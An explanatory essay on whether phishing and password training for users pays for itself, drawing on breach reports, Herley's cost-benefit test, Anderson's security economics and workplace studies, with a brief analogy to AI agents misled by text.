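# The economic case against relying on user training for security

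## What does it mean to rely on users for security?

Phishing is fraud in which a message or website poses as a trusted party to make someone hand over a password, run a program or send money. Organisations defend themselves partly with technology and partly with user training, which includes courses, tips and exercises that are supposed to teach people to recognise and avoid attacks. The economic case against relying on training is that it uses more time and money than it saves, or that the same money would protect more people if spent on something else. Developers of AI agents (language models that use tools such as a browser or email to carry out tasks) now face a similar choice, because misleading text can steer an agent into harmful actions much as it can a person.

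Phishing is a common way into organisations, though not the most common. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of cases, software vulnerabilities in 31% and abuse of login credentials in 13%. Some of those credentials were probably stolen by earlier phishing, so the 16% is likely too low.

### From a full mailbox to a stolen account

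On 3 September 2022, the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, received a phishing email. The sender posed as the university's IT helpdesk and claimed that the reader's mailbox was full, that no new messages could arrive, and that the reader had to click a link to keep using the account. The logo and signature were right, but the German was clumsy, probably because it had been translated by software. In *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities*, Springer, Senkowski and colleagues (2026) traced this email and three later waves to a campaign that had been running since 2020.

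The mail filter had the first chance to stop the message, but a poor one. The attacker had sent the email through a real account at another university, the Berliner Hochschule für Technik, so a check for forged sender addresses would not have flagged it. A stricter filter might have caught it on other grounds, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in its guidance for organisations, *Phishing attacks*, that blocking all suspicious mail also loses some legitimate mail, while moving it to a junk folder leaves users to sort through it.

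It was then up to the reader to notice the fraud, and there were some clues. The sender's address belonged to a university in Berlin, and the link led to an unrelated website with the Gelsenkirchen university's name added at the end of the address. A reader who clicked could still stop at the form. The forms in this campaign were plain pages that looked nothing like the university's own, and one from February 2023 had fields for an email address, a username, a password and the password again.

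Once the reader has typed the password, the login system determines whether the attacker can use it. If the system requires only a password, the attacker can log in. If it also requires something the attacker does not have, such as a security key (a small device that proves a login with a secret that never leaves it), the stolen password is not enough.

After a successful login, only the limits on the account restrain the attacker. Springer and colleagues tracked accounts that one attacker had taken over. The attacker would enter one university's network with one stolen login, then use a second to send mail from another university to people at a third. In one case, 11% of a university's staff and students received phishing emails within 14 days. Stolen accounts also sent spam about donations and free money, with up to 1,000 recipients per email and typically after 10 p.m., when technical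 staff had gone home. The spammer may have been someone else with the same passwords. A cap on how much mail one account can send overnight would have reduced this spam even though the passwords had been stolen. The NCSC notes more generally that the damage depends on what the stolen account has permission to do.

The mailbox story is now a little dated. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classified 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and found that 12.9% were about the reader's account, with cloud storage replacing mailboxes as the usual pretext. The attackers posed as a company in 63.5% of all the emails. Their requests varied much less than their stories, and 73.0% of the emails asked the reader to click a link, as the Gelsenkirchen one did.

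Outsiders can rarely see how much each defence contributes, but the NCSC gives one worked example. A financial company with about 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails disguised as urgent invoices, which carried malware rather than asking for passwords.

- The mail filter stopped 1,750 of the emails, or 97%.
- Staff ignored or reported 36 of the 50 that got through, and clicked on 14.
- On 13 of those 14 occasions the malware failed to run, because the device's software was up to date.
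- One device became infected. The company detected the malware contacting its operator, blocked it, and cleaned the device within hours.

Staff did reasonably well here, stopping 72% of the attacks that reached them. The filter and the software updates each stopped a larger share, and neither depended on anyone making a good decision at the moment of the attack.

### Advice, warnings and technical controls

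These defences fall into three kinds. Advice and training are meant to improve the user's decision ahead of time. A warning interrupts the user at the moment of decision, as when a browser covers a suspected phishing page with a red notice. A technical control prevents or limits harm whatever the user decides. Some defences fit more than one kind. A password manager that won't fill in a password on a fake site is a control for people who rely on it to enter their passwords, but only a hint for people who type the password anyway.

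| Kind of protection | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and training | Employers, in fees and working hours; customers of banks and websites, in their own time | Before any attack, and again with every repeat, whether or not an attack comes |
| Warnings | Browser makers and mail providers, who keep track of bad sites; users, in interruptions | At each suspicious click, false alarms included |
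| Technical controls | The organisation that buys and maintains them; users, in lost mail or extra login steps | Mostly at the start, then in upkeep and small daily frictions |

In embedded training, an organisation sends its staff a harmless fake phishing message and immediately shows a lesson to anyone who clicks. Only those who click spend time on the lesson, but everyone has to deal with the fake message. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues list other drawbacks that earlier researchers found, including stress and weariness with security messages in general.

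Warnings are appealing because they don't burden users until something looks wrong, but they can come too late. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang et al., 2020) studied phishing sites that imitated one large financial company between October 2018 and September 2019. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing services detected it about nine hours after the first visit, when about 62% of the victims' visits had already taken place. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach full coverage. At least 7.42% of visitors later suffered fraud.

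The same study describes a security measure that required no action from the victims. Many of the fake pages loaded images or other files from the real company's servers, so the company could see the visits. Because it ran the accounts, it could also work out which customers had visited and secure their accounts. A customer looking at a convincing page had much less information to act on.

Training still has value. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agency Wants Fresh Approach to Combat Phishing* expects good technical measures to significantly reduce attacks that get in through users. He or she still thinks it is worth teaching people to spot suspicious links, because attackers also target personal accounts, which an employer's controls may not cover, and because users who report odd emails supply intelligence. In the invoice case, staff reports were the first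 sign that anything had passed the filter.

### Who bears the loss

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it. Spam is a textbook example because it wastes recipients' time, and the spammer has no reason to care about a cost that others bear. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) estimates this cost for one campaign of 350 million messages, which brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds of someone's attention, the recipients together lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the American minimum wage of the time.

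Herley observes that defenders create externalities too. A bank that tells its customers to inspect every web address spends almost nothing on the advice, but the customers spend time following it. This is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for that time. If each of 1,000 employees receives 40 emails a day and spends ten extra seconds checking each one, the checks take 111 hours a day, roughly the working time of 14 full-time staff. The NCSC likewise concludes that people who examined every email in depth would not have enough time left for their jobs. People who see many false warnings also become less attentive and learn to click through all warnings, including the rare real one.

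These costs have to be weighed against the expected loss, which is the harm from an attack multiplied by the chance that it happens. If one bank customer in 200 loses €400 to phishing each year, the expected loss is €2 per customer per year. The one in 200 is the victimisation rate, the share of a population that falls victim to a given attack in a year. A bank that warns every customer about losing €400 is right about what a victim loses, but it is asking for effort from people whose average loss is €2.

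The idea that such incentives decide whether systems are secure comes largely from Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. His 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* begins with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they had a motive to spend the money well.

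Anderson's general rule is that trouble follows when the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when protection fails. In another example, which he borrows from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but not even $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson concludes that many security systems exist less to protect users than to serve other business aims, one of which is to "dump risk" on somebody else. The paper helped start a research field, although Anderson says in *Security Economics*, a later retrospective, that the field's origins are more complicated than that.

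The German universities fit the rule well. A university that lets users into its mail server with only a password saves itself some trouble, but part of the harm falls on whichever university receives the next batch of phishing. Staff training fits less clearly, because the employer pays wages for the hours employees spend on it, though the cost usually falls on a different department from the one that ordered the course. But as Ho and colleagues note, organisations also run training to satisfy regulations and insurers' guidelines. This gives them a reason to buy it whether or not it prevents any attacks.

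### One success among many attempts

Expected loss is an average, and averages can hide a problem particular to large organisations. The NCSC, in a post that Shostack + Friends Blog's *Phishing Defenses* quotes, observes that attackers "only need one person to fall for a ruse" to get into a network. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

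1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an attacker emails 100 employees, each with a 1% chance of giving up a password, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Training that halved the individual chance to 0.5% would reduce this to 39%. With 1,000 employees, the same training would only reduce it from more than 99.9% to 99.3%, though it would still halve the expected number of stolen passwords, from ten to five. The training would therefore halve the loss if each stolen account caused separate damage, but it would do very little for a large organisation if one account were enough to reach everything that matters.

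The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, but this is not quite true of real attempts. Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation over eight months. In the first month 9.7% clicked, and by the end 56% had clicked at least once. On average, about 12.7% of recipients fell for each message. If the attempts had been independent, that rate would have caught about 64 to 66% of employees by the end. The actual figure is lower because some people clicked repeatedly while others hardly ever did. Attempts on different people are also linked, since one employee's report can lead the IT department to delete the same email from everyone else's inbox. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that the risk grows with many attempts than for forecasting how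 large it will be.

### What the economic case has to show

Showing that people still click on malicious links after training is not enough to make an economic case against it, because filters also miss emails and software also has flaws, and organizations still use both. An economic case needs one of two findings.

The first is that training costs more than it saves. The cost must include everyone's time as well as the vendor's fee, and the saving must be a reduction in expected loss, not just a better score on simulated phishing. Herley applies a similar test to the advice websites give their users and finds that much of it fails.

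The other argument is that spending the money elsewhere would protect more, which can be true even when training pays for itself. If a course costs €20,000 and prevents €30,000 of losses, it is worth buying on its own. But if the organisation has only €20,000, and a better login system at that price would prevent €90,000 of losses, it should buy the login system. The money could also go to defences unrelated to phishing, such as fixing software vulnerabilities. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list of those known to be exploited.

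The two questions also affect each other, because a good control leaves less harm for training to prevent. In the NCSC's invoice case, 14 clicks led to one infection. If training had halved the clicks to seven, it would have prevented half an infection on average. If every click had led to an infection, as might have happened on devices without the updates, the same training would have prevented seven. An estimate of what training is worth therefore has to specify which controls are already in place. An estimate from an organisation with weak controls will overstate the value of training in organisations with better ones.

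## Are people the weakest link?

In 2000 the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that "people are the weakest link in the chain". The same year Kevin Mitnick, a famous hacker turned security adviser, told a US Senate committee that he had obtained more passwords by tricking people than by cracking them. He said the millions that companies spent on firewalls and encryption were wasted because these measures didn't address the weakest link. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich quote both men in *Transforming the “Weakest Link”* (2001) and note that the phrase was already common among researchers. The phrase matters to the economic case because it makes training people look like the obvious way to spend a security budget.

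### The evidence for it

Attackers do target people. Verizon found that 16% of breaches began with phishing and another 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone. Several of the year's best-known ransomware attacks started this way. Deception also seems to work better outside email. In 35 simulated campaigns that used phone calls, text messages and similar channels, the median success rate was 40% higher than in email campaigns.

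The NCSC's invoice case also supports the claim that people are the weakest link. Staff let through 28% of the attacks that reached them, while the mail filter let through 2.8% and the up-to-date software 7%. However, the filter had already removed the easy cases.

But a chain breaks when any one link breaks, whereas these emails had to get past the filter, the staff and the software in turn. The share that got past all three is the product of the three rates:

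50/1,800 × 14/50 × 1/14 = 1/1,800.

Halving any one of the rates would halve the expected number of infections, so an organisation deciding where to spend its money needs to know which defence it can improve most cheaply, not which one fails most often. The comparison to a chain fits better when applied to the staff alone, since one click among many employees may be enough to cause an infection.

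### What the "human element" counts

People who argue that users are the weakest link usually cite a statistic from Verizon's annual report. In the 2026 edition, 62% of breaches involved a "human element", up from 60% the year before. Verizon considers that change too small to deserve much analysis. The figure counts only unintentional contributions, so it excludes employees who steal data on purpose.

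DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributes data to the report, reproduces the previous year's breakdown:

| Component of the human element, 2025 edition | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Abuse of login credentials | 32% |
| Social actions, such as phishing and pretexting | 23% |
| Errors | 14% |
| Interaction with malware | 7% |

These add up to 76%, more than the total of 60%, because one breach can fall into several categories. Only some of the categories describe a person being fooled. According to Security Boulevard's *The Humanity of Data Breaches* (2025), the errors include misconfigured servers and passwords that developers left in public code, which no phishing course would prevent. The largest category, credential abuse, means that an attacker used a real login. The user may have given it away, but the category does not show how the attacker got it or why a password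 alone was enough.

The 62% figure counts breaches that involved a person at some point, but it doesn't identify what caused them. Verizon also found that third parties, such as suppliers and software vendors, were involved in 48% of breaches. Since the two figures add up to 110%, at least a tenth of all breaches involved both. Many of the year's prominent cloud breaches resulted from missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) or from accounts with more access than they needed. Such a breach can be a human failure, a supplier's failure and a configuration failure at once.

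The share of breaches with a human element can also rise without anyone behaving worse. Suppose an organisation has 100 breaches, 62 with a human element and 38 without. If better software updates had prevented half of the 38, the human element would appear in 62 of 81 breaches, or 77%, even though staff made just as many mistakes. A dataset of breaches also leaves out the attacks that people stopped, like the 36 invoice emails that staff ignored or reported.

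Readers of the statistic often overlook this. SANS, a large security training organisation, took the 2024 figure of 68% to mean that people are the greatest risk to an organisation in *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024). Verizon's own web page for the 2026 edition mentions the human element under "the most frequent causes". The full report is more careful and advises, "People are not computers. Plan accordingly."

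### Rules that staff could not follow

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), the best-known attack on the weakest-link view, is slightly older than Schneier's sentence. Adams and Sasse studied how people handled passwords at work, after a technology company became concerned about the cost of resetting them. A web questionnaire drew 139 responses, about half from that company and the rest from organisations around the world. Adams and Sasse then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and a construction firm. They analysed the answers with grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from what people tell them.

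Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The true share may be higher, because the other half left the question blank. Password rules were a large part of the reason. One employee said he wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Others numbered a single word (name1, name2, name3), but similar passwords are easy to confuse, so they wrote these down too.

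Some rules also clashed with the way people worked. The technology company insisted on individual passwords for tasks that teams did together, though staff thought shared ones would make more sense. At the construction firm, a department wanted group passwords for things like personal email, and staff refused.

Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Security departments see people getting round the rules, conclude that users are "inherently insecure", and bring in stricter rules. These take more effort, so people get round them too.

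This evidence has limits. People reported their own behaviour, there was no comparison group with easier rules, and nobody measured whether the workarounds led to break-ins. The paper also shows that users could be ignorant about security. One employee thought a wife's maiden name would be hard for a stranger to guess. Adams and Sasse blame this ignorance on the security departments, which told users as little as possible, and call for more training as well as better design. The technology company responded with something between the two, a program that tried to crack employees' passwords and gave advice to those whose passwords it broke.

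Sasse and colleagues tested the blame-the-user view more directly at the British telecoms company BT. BT's security staff believed that a few careless "repeat offenders", who needed six or more password resets a month, were behind the rising number of resets. In six months of helpdesk logs, 91.7% of resets came from everyone else. The paper concludes that more than 90% of users could not cope with their passwords, which doesn't follow, because 91.7% is a share of resets, not users. But the logs do refute the repeat-offender theory. Even among the repeat offenders' calls, 30% came from temporary staff, mostly because of administrative problems.

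A separate survey of 144 BT employees found that they had an average of 16 passwords each. People seldom forgot a password completely. More often, they got it slightly wrong or typed one for another system, and the login system counted both as failures.

The paper gives a hypothetical example close to phishing, in which a hacker phones employees, says he is from IT support, and asks for their passwords. The company's real IT support often asks for passwords too, because many of the PCs have no administrator account. Telling employees to be suspicious would help little, since the real request looks just like the fraudulent one. The company could solve the problem by setting up the accounts and never asking for a password again.

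Schneier came to hold a similar view. In *Security Design* he writes that "we must stop trying to fix the user to achieve security" and that designers should build systems that work whatever people do. He points out that users have spent two decades learning that links are for clicking.

### Error as a product of the system

Safety researchers had already had the same argument about accidents. In *Human error*, Reason (2000), a psychologist writing for doctors, criticises the "person approach", which looks for the origins of an error in the individual who made it. He objects that this approach separates the unsafe act from the system around it. An investigator who starts from the system would ask what made the error likely and why nothing stopped it from causing harm.

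*Moving from a “Human-as-Problem” to a “Human-as-Solution” Cybersecurity Mindset* (Zimmermann and Renaud, 2019) describes an influential 1930s study that blamed 88% of industrial accidents on unsafe acts by people. Employers responded with strict rules, awareness posters and the removal of unreliable workers. Decades later, researchers studying air traffic control and nuclear aircraft carriers were struck by how few accidents happened in such complicated systems. They credited backup arrangements, respect for expertise regardless of rank, and a culture in which staff could report errors without fear.

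Zimmermann and Renaud examined the cybersecurity strategies of five governments, reports from five security companies and statements by hackers, and concluded that nearly everyone treats people as the problem. Organisations therefore try to exclude people from decisions, train them or constrain them with policies. Zimmermann and Renaud would rather organisations assumed by default that staff mean well, learned from what goes right, and put as much effort into recovering from attacks as into resisting them.

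Zimmermann and Renaud somewhat overstate their diagnosis. People's lack of awareness or skills appeared as a problem in 10 of their 11 groups of sources, but software vulnerabilities appeared in nine. They conclude that "almost all" the problems are human ones by attributing the vulnerabilities to the developers who made or missed them. Their proposal rests mostly on analogies with other fields, and they illustrate it with a fictional organisation. The analogy with safety is imperfect because attackers, unlike accidents, study the defences and adapt to them.

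### A budget for compliance

Adams and Sasse showed individual rules failing. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) offers an explanation of how rules that are each reasonable can fail together. Its authors interviewed 17 employees at two large organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefit, both for themselves and for their employer. Beautement and colleagues conclude that people comply up to a point, after which compliance declines. Each new demand uses up some of their willingness to comply, so managers should treat that willingness as a limited budget and use it where it matters most.

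Take an employee who will put up with about 20 minutes of security tasks a day. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Time | Demand | Minutes | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Log in to four systems, each with its own password | 4 | 16 |
| Morning | Unlock the screen ten times | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Until 15:00 | Spend ten extra seconds checking each of 40 emails | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 15:00 | Invent a new password because the old one has expired | 5 | 1.8 |
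| 16:00 | Send a customer's file through the approved encrypted service | 6 | −4.2 |

At 16:00 she gives up and attaches the file to an ordinary email. Earlier, low-value security demands have left her too little time to send it by the secure method, which would have protected a customer. Anyone who investigates only her decision to use email will see a careless employee and may send her on a course, which takes up more of her time. If the company had given her a single login for all four systems, saving three minutes, and stopped making passwords expire, saving five, she would have had 9.8 minutes left and could have sent the file securely.

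Beautement and colleagues stress that people's willingness to comply depends on what they believe about the costs and benefits, and that managers can influence those beliefs. It is therefore not a fixed number of minutes. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a broad review of human factors in security, is broadly consistent with this, listing lack of time and lack of organisational support among the things that discourage secure behaviour. Herley, writing a year after the compliance budget paper, went further and argued that refusing security advice can be entirely rational.

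### Where redesign runs out

Better design cannot remove every decision. Somebody at a helpdesk has to judge whether a caller who says she has lost her phone really works there. Verizon notes that defending against pretexting requires rules that fit each department's business, and that it is hard to train support staff not to be helpful. A rule to call back on a known number makes the decision easier, but staff still have to follow it when the caller is upset and in a hurry.

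Redesign also moves decisions to other people. Someone has to turn on multifactor authentication, and in one set of cloud data 37% of organisations had an administrator account with it switched off. Verizon describes choosing the minimum permissions for each cloud account as almost impossible under normal time pressure. This resembles what Adams and Sasse heard from office workers about passwords. Moving a decision from 1,000 employees to three administrators is usually worthwhile because three people can specialise, but a mistake by one of them can expose everybody.

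Blaming the design can be as hard to refute as blaming the user. Zimmermann and Renaud observe that one can trace any breach to some human's failing, even if it is only a failure to install an update. It is just as easy, after any click, to think of a design that would have made the click harmless. There is also always a designer or manager behind the design, so the argument can end up blaming people again, with designers or managers in place of users.

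In *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026), the word managers used most when describing their barriers to better security was "employees". The study faults the managers instead, partly because so few of them made security training mandatory. But it acknowledges recent doubts about whether some of that training, including phishing training, works.

One way to test whether unworkable rules cause workarounds is to predict the effect of a specific change before making it. If they do, abolishing monthly password changes should reduce resets and written-down passwords, compared with a similar department that keeps them. Sasse and colleagues admitted in 2001 that nobody had systematically studied the effects of forced changes. The compliance budget also has to be tested with advance predictions. If a manager infers that the budget has run out whenever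 someone breaks a rule, the idea can explain any violation afterwards without predicting any. A test would add a demand in one area, such as more frequent logins, and check whether compliance falls in an unrelated one.

Ho and colleagues' phishing trial partly supports both sides. Far too many employees clicked for a few careless people to be the explanation. But the clicks were unevenly spread among people with the same employer and email system, so differences between people also matter.

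### Blame, fear and silence

Blaming people for security mistakes, even when they are at fault, does harm if it stops them from reporting those mistakes, because a report may be the security team's first warning. Recent surveys suggest that many people do keep quiet. Cyber Daily's *Quarter of Aussie workers ‘too embarrassed’ to report security incidents* (2026) reports that a quarter of 200 employees surveyed in Australia and New Zealand said they were too embarrassed to report security mistakes. ITPro's *The worst thing an employee could do* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which a quarter of workers were too scared to report problems, and another in which nearly half of security practitioners said they had been told to keep a breach quiet.

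Senior people aren't much better. In a survey by the security firm Arctic Wolf, reported by CIO Dive, nearly two-thirds of senior IT executives had clicked on phishing links, and 17% of them had not reported it. ITPro's headline figure from the same research is that 77% of security leaders said they would fire staff who fall for phishing.

These numbers deserve some caution because most come from companies that sell security products, and the Australian survey comes from KnowBe4, which sells awareness training. They are also based on what people say about reporting, and none compares actual reporting rates in strict and lenient workplaces. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a case study of a safety-critical industrial organisation, found no such fear among its interviewees, who all said they would feel comfortable reporting an incident. That may reflect a good safety culture, but the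 researchers spoke to people over the employer's own chat and video system, and the external workers they invited did not reply.

Experiments are better at separating the effects of punishment and training. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, ran a laboratory study that imitated what happens to employees who click in a simulated phishing message. Some participants got a brief training message and others a compulsory course. The researchers also varied the punishment, which could include losing part of their payment. CREST's *Phishing your staff* reports that simulated phishing had training benefits but that some versions harmed people's wellbeing. The brief training message made people less susceptible without hurting their mood, productivity or sense of fairness, so CREST recommends it over compulsory courses and punishment.

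Even without good data on reporting, it is clear that punishing people for security mistakes gives them a reason to hide them. Suppose a company dismisses anyone who gives away a password, and an employee has just done so. She will lose her job if she reports it, but if she says nothing, she will lose it only if somebody traces the breach to her, say, one time in five. The company cannot fix this by threatening a harsher penalty for hiding mistakes, because dismissal is the heaviest penalty it has and employees who admit mistakes already face it.

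Even some critics of blaming users have recommended policies that could discourage people from reporting break-ins. Sasse and colleagues suggested in 2001 that after a break-in through an employee's account, the employer should look into that person's past behaviour and punish bad habits, whether or not they had caused the break-in. An employee who kept her password under her mouse mat would then have good reason to hope that nobody noticed the break-in.

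Reason still allows for some punishment. He argues that people will report errors only in a "just culture", where everyone understands which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy. A company could treat clicking on a phishing link as blameless and deliberately concealing it as blameworthy. The employee who gave away her password would then be safer if she reported it.

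## When is it rational to ignore security advice?

An employee who has used up her compliance budget might still follow the next rule if her employer dropped a few others. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that users are mostly right to ignore security advice even when they have some of that budget left, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm it prevented. Everyone who follows a piece of advice has to make the effort, often every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims that year.

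### The cost-benefit test

The argument needs four quantities, each for one kind of attack over one year:

- p is the victimisation rate, the share of users who fall victim.
- H is the harm to each victim, in hours or in money.
- Δp is the amount by which the advice lowers p.
- ΔCost is the effort that the advice demands of each user, in the same units as H.

Without the advice, the average user loses p·H a year. With it, the average user loses (p − Δp)·H to the attack and spends ΔCost on the advice. Users come out ahead only if

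(p − Δp)·H + ΔCost < p·H,

which simplifies to

ΔCost < Δp·H.

Herley complains that people who write security advice usually check only that it reduces risk (Δp > 0). Nearly any tip passes that check, which ignores the cost to users (ΔCost) and so treats their time as free.

Some advice would fail the test even if it worked perfectly. Suppose that 1% of users fall victim to an attack each year and that each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is then six minutes per user a year, and advice that halves the risk saves three. If the advice takes four minutes a year to follow, it takes more time than it saves, but a more effective version might be worth having. If it takes 20 minutes, even a version that prevented every attack would take more time than it saved. Herley writes this second condition as ΔCost > p·H. It is useful because anyone can check it without knowing how well the advice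 works, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

### Reading web addresses

Herley's main example is the advice to inspect a site's web address before typing a password. The advice began as a simple tip, but phishers adapted to each version, so advisers had to keep adding rules. Most of the rules have exceptions.

| Phisher's trick | Rule for the user | Legitimate exception |
|---|---|---|
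| Use a bare numeric address | Distrust numeric addresses | Home routers, and saved copies of pages at Google and Yahoo |
| Misspell the name, with the digit 1 for the letter l in "paypal" | Read the name letter by letter | PayPal loads some content from a differently named site |
| Register the right name with the wrong ending | Check the ending | Amazon has sites with several national endings |
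| Put the real site's full address at the front of a longer one | Read the site name from right to left | Some services that relay web pages add their own name at the end |

These rules are hard even for experts. Herley reverses one of them in his own list, saying that an institution's name should appear in the path (the part after the slash) and not in the host name, which identifies the site. And the rules can only expose fakes, because an address that breaks none of them may still belong to a phisher.

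To estimate what this effort could save, he takes a victimisation rate of 0.37% a year and supposes that each victim spends ten hours sorting out the mess. The average user's expected loss is

0.0037 × 10 hours = 0.037 hours = 2.22 minutes a year.

A user who spends one minute a day reading addresses spends 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much time as the average user loses to phishing. That comparison already assumes that reading addresses prevents all phishing. For a minute a day to break even, 61% of users would have to fall victim every year.

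Herley also converts the times into money. He again values an hour at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50, so an hour from each of 180 million online adults is worth $2.6 billion. Each year, cleaning up after phishing costs the country $96 million, and a daily minute of reading addresses would cost $15.9 billion. The totals add no evidence, since both multiply the per-person figures by the same number, but they make it harder to think of the minute as free.

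The 2.22 minutes covers only clean-up time. For stolen money, Herley uses an estimate of $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million users. He says this would pay for 2.6 minutes of a minimum-wage worker's time, though the correct figure is about 2.7. He also values time at the minimum wage here, after using twice that rate earlier. At the higher rate, 33 cents pays for only 1.4 minutes, which brings the total loss to about 3.6 minutes per user per year. The daily minute still adds up to about 100 times that over a year.

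Herley makes a larger mistake in calculating the daily limit. He supposes that some advice halves the risk of phishing and concludes that it should take less than 0.36 seconds a day. But 0.36 seconds is the full 2.22 minutes divided by 365, so it is the limit for advice that removes the risk entirely. For advice that halves the risk, the limit is 0.18 seconds. The mistake makes the advice look better than it should, though both limits are too short for anyone to read a web address.

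He did not measure the daily minute, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Ten seconds a day would come to 61 minutes a year, still 27 times the clean-up time. Even one second a day, or six minutes a year, would exceed the average user's combined loss of time and money to phishing, which is equivalent to 3.6 minutes.

### How solid are the loss figures?

The result depends more on the low estimates of p and of the money lost, which come from an earlier paper, *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008). *A Profitless Endeavor* bases the rate, p, on two measurements. A browser toolbar recorded 436,000 users for three weeks, and 101 of them typed a password they had used before into a known phishing site, which is about 0.4% a year. A separate estimate, from visitor counts on phishing sites, was 0.34%.

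The resulting 0.37% includes everyone who typed a password at a phishing site, whether or not they lost anything. Some would have changed the password in time, and a bank might have blocked the transfer. Herley and Florêncio therefore assumed that half of these people had an account compromised, and that each of those lost $200:

0.0037 × 0.5 × 165 million users × $200 = $61 million.

The 2009 paper leaves out the 0.5 when it counts clean-up time. If only people with compromised accounts needed the ten hours, the average loss would be 1.11 minutes a year instead of 2.22.

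Using $200 lowers the estimate. It is the median loss in a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner, whereas the mean was $886. Normally, one should multiply the number of victims by the mean loss to get a total, but Herley and Florêncio preferred the median because a few exaggerated claims can greatly inflate a mean. In a government survey on identity theft, one respondent claimed to have lost $485,000. Excluding that claim kept the national estimate at $15.6 billion instead of $27.9 billion. This is a good reason to distrust the mean, but the median misses any large losses that are real. Herley and Florêncio say their total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

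They also rejected Gartner's victimisation rate of 2.18%. Victims are probably more willing than other people to answer a survey about fraud, and if they are five times as likely to respond, the survey's estimate will be almost five times the true rate. Most of the surveys they reviewed had a margin of error larger than the rate being measured.

But if Gartner was right that 2.18% of users each lost $886 and ten hours, the average loss would be worth 93 minutes of a user's time a year. Following advice for a minute a day would still take almost four times that. Ten seconds a day would take only 61 minutes a year, so advice that prevented two-thirds of phishing would save about as much time as it took. A minute a day is therefore too much with either set of figures, but the conclusion that even a quick glance is too much depends on the low ones.

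### Password rules

Websites commonly tell users to choose long passwords that mix different kinds of characters and are not in a dictionary. They also tell users to change passwords often and never to write them down, share them or reuse them. The average user had 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, and would have had to remember almost four times as many to stop reusing them.

Herley goes through the rules and finds that most of them address the wrong attack. A strong password doesn't help against phishing or malware that records keystrokes, because the attacker receives the password itself. Strength does help against guessing, but a six-digit PIN is strong enough if the site locks the account after a few wrong guesses. A PIN is not enough if the attacker can test guesses without going through the site's login page, for example after stealing its password file. Changing a stolen password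 helps only if the thief has not used it yet. A password written down and kept in a wallet is exposed to people who can get at the wallet, but not to remote attackers.

The rule against reuse has a clearer purpose, since it stops someone who steals one password from opening other accounts with it. Herley calls this a minor reduction in risk, but he has no figure for it. He also lacks figures for most of the other rules, because nobody had published data on how many accounts were lost through weak, old or reused passwords. In *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011) he is more guarded about strong passwords, saying it is unclear whether their benefit exceeds their cost.

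Herley's one attempt to quantify the benefit uses PayPal and contains an error. In Computer Weekly's *PayPal security measures help stamp out fraud*, PayPal's security chief, Michael Barrett, said that the company's total fraud was 41 basis points (0.41%). Herley quotes that figure but then multiplies PayPal's revenue by 0.49% to get $8.8 million a year. Divided among 70 million users, that is about 13 cents each, or one minute of work at the minimum wage. He concludes that all the security advice PayPal's users receive should take them no more than a minute a year.

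Barrett was almost certainly talking about a share of payments, not revenue. eBay (2007), which then owned PayPal, reported a loss rate of exactly 0.41% for the last quarter of 2006 and defined it as a share of the total value of payments. Payments in that quarter were $11.0 billion, so the losses were about $45 million, five times what Herley calculated for a whole year.

The corresponding figures that eBay published for 2008 allow a better estimate:

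| Quarter of 2008 | Payments | Loss rate | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $14.4 billion | 0.24% | $35 million |
| Second | $14.9 billion | 0.27% | $40 million |
| Third | $14.8 billion | 0.29% | $43 million |
| Fourth | $16.0 billion | 0.33% | $53 million |

The total is about $171 million, or $2.42 for each of the 70.4 million accounts active at the end of the year. That equals 20 minutes of work at the minimum wage instead of one.

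Even the 20 minutes is a loose upper limit, because the losses include every kind of fraud. Barrett told Computer Weekly that phishing was not very high on the list, and according to Dark Reading's *PayPal CSO* (2007), he did not count it among PayPal's top five threats. The correction still matters, because 20 minutes a year, or about three seconds a day, is too little for most daily precautions but plenty for choosing one good password and using it only for PayPal. Even that would be hard to justify with Herley's figure of one minute.

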